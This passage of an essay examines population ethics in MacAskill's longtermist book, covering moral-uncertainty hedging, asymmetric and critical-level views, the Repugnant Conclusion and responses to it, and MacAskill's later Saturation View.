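The same happens with theories on which each new person counts for less as the population grows. Greaves and Ord also include two person-affecting theories. Presentism counts only people who exist by the time of the choice, and necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whatever we choose. Both theories give the new person a value of exactly zero.

The reason is slightly different for extinction. Greaves and Ord imagine that humanity will last another million years, with seven billion new people each century. The present generation could give up 0.1 percent of its lifetime wellbeing to make imminent extinction less likely by one in 100,000. The expected gain is equivalent to 700 million lives, and the sacrifice is equivalent to seven million. The net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view, so the sacrifice is worthwhile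 for anyone whose credence in the total view is more than about 1 percent of their credence in the person-affecting view. A longer future would increase the expected gain for the same sacrifice.

The imbalance is even greater with space settlement. They suppose that present people could settle 100,000 planets, each for 200,000 years, by giving up a tenth of their quality of life for a century. Even if each planet had a tenth of Earth's population and lives there were half as good, the gain on the total view would be 100 million times the loss on the person-affecting view.

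These figures assume that a benefit to an existing person has the same value under both theories. If we instead scale the theories to give them equal influence, Greaves and Ord think it is much harder for one to outweigh the others, and they don't claim to know what would happen in practice.

Critical-level views don't lose influence in large populations, because each new life counts as much as the last. Greaves and Ord report that splitting credence among several critical-level views has the same effect as holding one such view, with its critical level at the weighted average. With 40 percent credence in the total view, which has a critical level of 0, and 10 percent in a view with a critical level of 10, the combined level is 2.

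This is the basis for MacAskill's "low but positive critical level". The level is positive as long as someone gives some credence to a positive critical level and none to a negative one, but it need not be low. For example, equal credence in the total view and in a critical level of 60 would give an effective level of 30, making a future full of people at +20 worse than one with no people. Greaves and Ord say that a lot of credence in very high critical levels could reverse their conclusions.

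### Problems with the hedge

Vinding, in *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”*, objects that the analysis seems to ignore asymmetric views. The objection is correct, because Greaves and Ord's list contains no theory on which miserable lives count for more than happy ones. They doubt that any serious theory they left out would keep its influence in large populations, because its case against a larger future would have to keep getting stronger as the number of people grew.

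Asymmetric views do that. Suppose that 99 percent of future people will live at +50 and 1 percent at −100. According to the Asymmetry, this future is bad, and a future with twice as many people in the same proportions is twice as bad. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, also identifies asymmetric views as theories whose stakes have no upper limit.

How much asymmetric views change the result depends on the scale. For example, a view might count suffering a thousand times as much as happiness. If it agrees with the total view about the value of happiness, a credence of about 5 percent in it is enough to make the future above bad in expectation. If it instead agrees with the total view about suffering and counts happiness for a thousandth as much, the required credence is about 98 percent. Vinding's claim that asymmetric views would substantially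 change the conclusion is therefore plausible but not certain, and it depends on the question that Greaves and Ord leave open.

They also set aside theories on which some outcomes are incomparable, which they call a moderately large restriction. This excludes the most defensible form of neutrality, on which having a child and having no child are on a par. MacAskill writes that the method covers theories that try to capture the intuition of neutrality, but it covers only those that give every outcome a definite value.

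The hedge also brings back a milder form of the Sadistic Conclusion. With an effective level of 4, each new life at +3 counts as −1 and a life of torment at −100 counts as −104, so adding 105 people with decent lives is worse than adding one person in torment. At a critical level of 10, it would take only 16 people. MacAskill raises this objection against the critical-level view, then two pages later adopts a policy with the same implication. He can answer that the policy is only a way to act while unsure and that he doesn't believe the tormented life is the better addition, but the policy would still require him to choose it.

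The hedge also conflicts with his argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. At a critical level of 4, world A is worth 96 million and A+ is worth −203 million, so he should choose A, which violates dominance addition. But he still faces repugnant choices, because 101 million people at +5 are worth 101 million, more than A. For any population of excellent lives, the method favours some much larger population of lives just above the effective critical level. Greaves and Ord call this the Effective Weak Repugnant Conclusion and admit that it may be a reason to reject the method for extreme cases.

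They compare it to a mugger who promises an unlimited reward in return for your wallet. If any probability that he is telling the truth were enough, however tiny, you would have to hand over the wallet. The example doesn't show that buying home insurance is irrational, and they think choices about extinction are more like buying insurance, because everyone should have at least about 1 percent credence in the total and critical-level views. They don't argue against readers who would rather give up the method entirely.

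Plant thinks the details of the hedge hardly matter, because a low critical level is practically the same as the total view. That is true if future lives are very good. An effective critical level of 4 removes 5 percent of the value of a new life at +80, but 80 percent of the value of one at +5. Plant adds that the case for longtermism would get weaker as the critical level rises, even if future lives are generally good.

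### What follows for extinction

MacAskill concludes that the early extinction of the human race would be "a truly enormous tragedy" (p. 189). He also says that, if future people are sufficiently well off, a civilisation that lasts twice as long or is twice as large is twice as good. Hyde calls this an applied version of the Repugnant Conclusion but leaves out the condition that people be sufficiently well off. Under the hedge, that condition means their welfare is above the effective critical level. Doubling the number of people therefore doubles a gain if they are at +80, but doubles a loss if they are at +2, because +2 is below that level.

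So the chapter supports preventing extinction only if the future is likely to be good enough, which MacAskill discusses in chapter 9. He argues there that the badness of the worst possible world would far exceed the goodness of the best, but that the best is so much more likely that we have some reason to expect the future to be good on balance. Vinding objects that this still assumes happy lives can make up for extremely bad ones.

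## Does the fact that every view has costs justify accepting the Repugnant Conclusion?

The impossibility theorems don't by themselves justify accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. If every theory has some implication that seems clearly false, one such implication can't be enough to reject a theory, so the Repugnant Conclusion is not a decisive objection to the total view. But to accept the conclusion, one must also think it less bad than what the rival theories imply. The theorems can't settle that comparison, and MacAskill has since developed a theory that he hopes avoids the conclusion.

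### One cost among many

In 2021, MacAskill signed a statement with Stéphane Zuber and 27 others. Hyde summarises it as claiming that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion should no longer be the central goal of population axiology, and that a theory isn't inadequate just because it implies the conclusion. Neither claim implies that the conclusion is true or that the total view is the best theory, so someone could sign the statement and still count the conclusion heavily against the total view.

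Chappell defends the same step by arguing that if every view has drawbacks, a critic can't refute one by pointing to a drawback, and has to describe an alternative and show that its drawbacks are less serious. He adds that utilitarians aren't the only ones who face this problem, because any complete moral theory needs an account of which outcomes are better. A theory without one looks more attractive only because nobody can check what it implies.

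The same puzzle arises within a single life. A century at +100 welfare a year totals 10,000, while two million drab years at +0.01 a year total 20,000. If a life's value is the sum of its welfare, the drab life is better for the person who lives it. Chappell finds that as hard to believe as the Repugnant Conclusion, and suggests that whatever avoids this result within a life might also work for populations. He hopes for a theory on which extra lives add less value as the population grows, though Arrhenius showed that Ng's theory of this kind implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

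Hyde also complains that MacAskill gives no reason to tolerate the Repugnant Conclusion except that its premises are plausible. Hyde overlooks the chapter's objections to the average and critical-level views, which are also reasons to tolerate the total view's drawbacks. But the comparison is short. Plant counts about four pages in defence of the total view.

Plant worries more that the signed statement may lead lay readers to think philosophers have reluctantly accepted the total view, which many of them still dismiss. MacAskill does tell readers that deep disagreement remains (p. 186), so the complaint applies more strongly to his first chapter, where he calls the premises of longtermism simple and not particularly controversial.

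### Refusing without a replacement

Alexander rejects the conclusion without claiming to have a theory that avoids it. In *Book Review* he compares the argument to a mugging by a philosopher, who gets him to agree to harmless premises and then derives a terrible conclusion from them. His tentative rule is that creating people with bad lives is always bad, and that creating people with good but below-average lives is neutral to slightly bad. He says he will switch to other axioms if someone proves that this rule also has terrible implications. If all axioms have terrible implications, he will refuse to extend any of them to extreme cases.

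A reader replied by citing Arrhenius's 2000 theorem. Every real population contains someone below average, so the reader thought that following the rule consistently would end the human race. The reader also pointed out that the rule gives some good lives a negative value, which leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. Alexander answered on Astral Codex Ten that he had forgotten about the theorem, and he changed his rule. Under the new rule, it is wrong to create people with bad lives, but there is no moral rule about creating people with good ones. He would decide those cases by how he felt that day and how likely the choice was to lead to something terrible. The new rule avoids the theorem only because it doesn't rank all populations.

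Alexander says that he is more certain the conclusion is bad than that every step towards it is valid, so he rejects some step without knowing which. That is a reasonable response to a paradox. His refusal to consider extreme cases is harder to defend as a response to longtermism, because the argument for longtermism depends on future populations in the quadrillions.

How bad the conclusion is also depends on what a life barely worth living is like. Alexander used surveys that MacAskill cites to estimate, very roughly, that 10 percent of people have lives below zero. A life at zero would then resemble that of someone at the tenth percentile, which in the United States means an income of about $15,000 a year. He said this made little difference to him because he objects to making people worse off to add more people, no matter how well they still live.

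A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that anyone has a principled way to follow this reasoning only partway, drawing on an argument by the economist Tyler Cowen. It applies to any theory that can compare any two options and gives weight to welfare. As we add lives barely worth living to a world of torment, either the added welfare eventually outweighs everything else, or each addition counts for less and less and that world never becomes better than a world of bliss.

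The first option leads to the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The second means that numbers hardly matter beyond some point, which the contributor thought effective altruists couldn't accept. The contributor preferred to say that some values can't be compared and that we need judgement to choose between them. A commenter raised the option of following principles until their implications become too crazy. The contributor replied that no further principle could tell us when to stop.

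Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and essayist, blames the Repugnant Conclusion on the idea of summing value. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *We owe the future, but why?* he writes that utilitarians treat good and evil like mounds of dirt that they can always trade, with more always being better. On that view, enough stubbed toes would be as bad as the Holocaust. He allows that other moral theories may also have repugnant implications, but argues that repugnance comes in degrees. He thinks theories of rights or duties lead to it less readily, because they don't require anyone to maximise value.

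Hoel is right that the costs of different views vary in degree, and Chappell's principle also requires comparing them. But Hoel doesn't explain how a theory of rights or duties would rank two futures with different populations, so he offers no alternative to compare with the total view.

Another forum commenter objected to readers who treat MacAskill's argument as utilitarian. The argument relies on the impossibility theorems, moral uncertainty and objections to neutrality, and non-utilitarians have also defended the Repugnant Conclusion. MacAskill says in Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* that he is neither a pluralist nor a utilitarian. The commenter is correct, but the total view still sums welfare, so Hoel's objection applies to it even without the rest of utilitarianism.

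### Higher and lower goods

A precise version of Hoel's idea that some goods differ in kind avoids Arrhenius's theorems, whose proofs assume that a finite number of slight steps connects any two levels of welfare. The philosopher Elliott Thornley credits Teruji Thomas and Erik Carlson with questioning this assumption. He illustrates the doubt with Roger Crisp's story of a soul who must choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster with mild pleasures. Each extra day makes the oyster's life slightly better, but many people think that no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

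A lexical view fits this judgement by giving each life two scores, one for higher goods such as autonomy, love and meaning, and one for lower goods such as sensual pleasure. It ranks populations by their total of higher goods and uses lower goods only to break ties. Suppose an excellent life scores (5, 0), a life barely worth living (0, 1) and a terrible life (−5, 0). A trillion lives barely worth living score (0, 1 trillion), so they are worse than one excellent life and can't make up for one terrible life.

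The lexical view therefore avoids both the Repugnant and the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Thornley shows that it also meets all five conditions of the 2011 theorem. To prove that theorem, Arrhenius uses a long series of slight losses that takes someone from an excellent life to a terrible one. On the lexical view, a slight loss affects only lower goods, so no series of slight losses can make an excellent life terrible.

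Thornley restores the theorem by replacing slight losses with slight risks. Suppose that raising a million people from lives barely worth living to excellent ones makes up for giving one person an extra one-in-a-thousand risk of a much worse life. If we repeat this a thousand times, with a different million people each time, that person is certain to have the worse life and a billion others have excellent ones. If every step is acceptable and "at least as good as" is transitive, the whole change is acceptable. A condition about slight risks therefore implies the original condition, even when the loss is large.

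Thornley's other condition requires that giving enough people more of a lower good such as pleasure can make up for some tiny increase in the risk that one person loses a higher good such as autonomy. The increase can be as small as one in 10¹⁰⁰. The lexical view has to reject this condition and let that risk outweigh any amount of pleasure. Hoel has a similar problem. He says that no number of hiccups could justify feeding a girl to sharks, but he would also have to say whether any number could justify a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of it.

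Someone could accept that implication or give up transitivity. But the outcomes of actual decisions are always uncertain, so using the lexical view to make them has drawbacks.

Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, object to lexical views even in cases that involve no risk. On such a view, if opera is a higher good and freedom from pain a lower one, an extra minute of opera for one person could outweigh lifelong severe intestinal pain for everyone else.

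### Does every theory imply the conclusion itself?

MacAskill argues that every theory has some serious cost. Budolfson and Spears go further, arguing that no plausible theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. The usual definition of that conclusion compares two complete populations, but they also count choices between adding some excellent lives and adding many lives barely worth living to a population that exists either way. In one such case, a thousand people already exist at a welfare level of −100.

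| Lives added | New average | Change in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 at +100 | −98.0 | +1,000 |
| 900 at +1 | −52.2 | +900 |
| 1,000 at 0 | −50.0 | 0 |
| 10 at −100 and 10,000 at +1 | −8.3 | +9,000 |

The average view ranks each of the last three additions above the ten excellent lives. In this wider sense it implies both the Repugnant and the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Unlike the total view, it also ranks adding a thousand neutral lives above adding ten excellent ones. Budolfson and Spears prove similar results for a large family of theories that they say includes critical-level views. But their condition, as worded, doesn't fit a view with a fixed critical level of 10. On that view each life at +1 counts as −9, whoever else exists, so adding such lives can never be better than adding excellent ones.

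The average view's rankings in the table depend on the existing people being so badly off that almost any large addition raises the average. A defender of the view could call this another form of Parfit's objection about hell and point out that the average view still prefers utopia to a vast, drab population when nobody else exists. Budolfson and Spears show that views other than the total view also let quantity outweigh quality, but this doesn't make the original Repugnant Conclusion easier to believe.

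Budolfson and Spears argue that even in realistic cases, the average view can favour a larger future population over a better-off one, because it includes past people in the average. Suppose 100 billion past people averaged +20 and 100 billion future people will average +80, for an overall average of 50. If there were 300 billion future people at +75 instead, the overall average would rise to about 61, although future people would be worse off. Budolfson and Spears conclude that uncertainty about population ethics matters less for policy than philosophers assume.

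Knutsson (2024) rejects the claim that every theory has serious drawbacks, because he denies that happiness can offset misery. Four of Arrhenius's six theorems assume that it can, and the other two compare levels of positive welfare, which he thinks doesn't exist. He favours the philosopher Clark Wolf's proposal from the 1990s to rank outcomes first by how much misery they contain, which makes an empty population the best possible one.

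However, this view implies that a world of blissful people who each have one minor frustration is worse than a world with nobody in it. He welcomes the conclusion that an empty world is best, but most people would consider it a serious drawback. He also suspects that authors stress the drawbacks of every view to make the total view easier to accept. Even if some authors do have this motive, it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

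### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

Vinding objects that MacAskill discusses the Repugnant Conclusion at length but leaves out the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which is harder to accept because it requires terrible lives. According to Vinding, MacAskill has called the Very Repugnant Conclusion the strongest objection to his favoured view. This is consistent with Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), where MacAskill lists it first among four implications of the total view that he finds very unintuitive.

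Vinding argues that the Very Repugnant Conclusion can't be dismissed as too far-fetched to matter. He says the ordinary version is far-fetched too, and that a very large future will almost certainly contain some extreme suffering, so we need to know whether happiness elsewhere can make up for it. He cites a small survey of 99 people in which about 45 percent said they would not endure even a minute of extreme suffering for any amount of happiness.

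Vinding considers another case even worse, which he calls "creating hell to please the blissful". It adds ten billion people at a welfare level of −100 and raises two trillion people, already almost as happy as possible, from +99 to +100. On the total view this is an improvement, because the gain of two trillion exceeds the loss of one trillion.

The theorems of 2009 and 2011 show that theories that avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion have other counterintuitive implications. So by Chappell's principle, the fact that the total view implies this conclusion doesn't refute it on its own, but it does make the total view compare less favourably with other theories.

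### MacAskill's position since 2022

In 2022 MacAskill was inclined to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. In the newsletter summary of Forethought's *The Saturation View*, he lists it among the total view's "major problems". He considers the saturation view, which comes from his work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, a plausible candidate for Parfit's Theory X. He still thinks there are fairly strong arguments for the total view, and he doesn't claim that anyone should believe the saturation view outright.

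The theory starts from a problem about copies. Suppose three very different people have welfare levels of +96, +98 and +100. Raising the first two to +100 is an improvement. If only welfare levels matter, the result is as good as three identical copies of the best-off person, so the copies are better than the original three. On almost any existing theory, the best future with fixed resources would repeat the most efficient kind of life as often as possible. MacAskill thinks this would lose something valuable. He argues that most people offered an extremely long life would choose a variety of wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if they could never get bored.

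On the Saturation View, the value of a world therefore depends on which kinds of experience exist as well as how good they are. MacAskill imagines all possible kinds as points on a map, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own point and the area around it, in proportion to its welfare. The brightness of any area rises more slowly as similar experiences accumulate, and it cannot exceed a fixed maximum. The value of a world is the total brightness from good experiences minus a separate total for bad ones.

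MacAskill adds that experiences barely above zero can cover only a small part of the map. For example, let *x* be the total welfare in a region and *C* the region's maximum value, and let the region's value be *Cx*/(*x* + *C*). If *C* is 10 for barely good experiences, even a trillion of them are worth less than 10. If *C* is 1,000 for excellent ones, a total welfare of 1,000 is worth 500. No number of barely good experiences can then match the excellent ones, and adding terrible experiences to the barely good ones only makes that world worse. The theory avoids both repugnant conclusions by taking the second of Cowen's two options, on which additional welfare counts for less and less.

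A commenter on MacAskill's forum summary of *The Saturation View* doubts that the view succeeds. If experiences can be arbitrarily complex, there may be no limit to how many different ones are possible. An enormous number of people could then each have unique experiences, some wonderful and some awful, that almost cancel out and leave a life barely worth living. Because no experience repeats, the value of these lives would add up, and enough of them could outweigh any number of terrible lives. The objection works only if the map has no overall limit. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* describes the map as having a fixed structure. If its total size is also fixed, new experiences will eventually crowd together and add less value.

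A more serious difficulty is that, by default, the theory applies the same limits to bad experiences as to good ones. If the limit for one kind of torment is 1,000 in the example above, a million people at −100 already make the world worse by about 999.99, and a second million add only 0.005. Parfit held the opposite view in *Reasons and Persons*: "The badness of extra suffering never declines." MacAskill admits that the implications for very bad worlds are hard to accept, but he thinks any theory that avoids fanaticism will have similar ones. Fanaticism lets a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh anything else. Removing the limit on the badness of suffering would bring it back for tiny chances of enormous harm.

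The theory also conflicts with the claim in chapter 8 that a civilisation twice as large is twice as good if its people are sufficiently well off. In the example, doubling a region's total welfare from 10 to 20 almost doubles its value, from 9.9 to 19.6, but doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000 raises its value by less than 5 percent, from 909 to 952. MacAskill expects value to grow almost in proportion to numbers until a great many very similar experiences exist, so extinction would still be an enormous loss. But for a civilisation that already fills much of the map, creating new kinds of good experience would matter more than adding people whose experiences resemble those of others.
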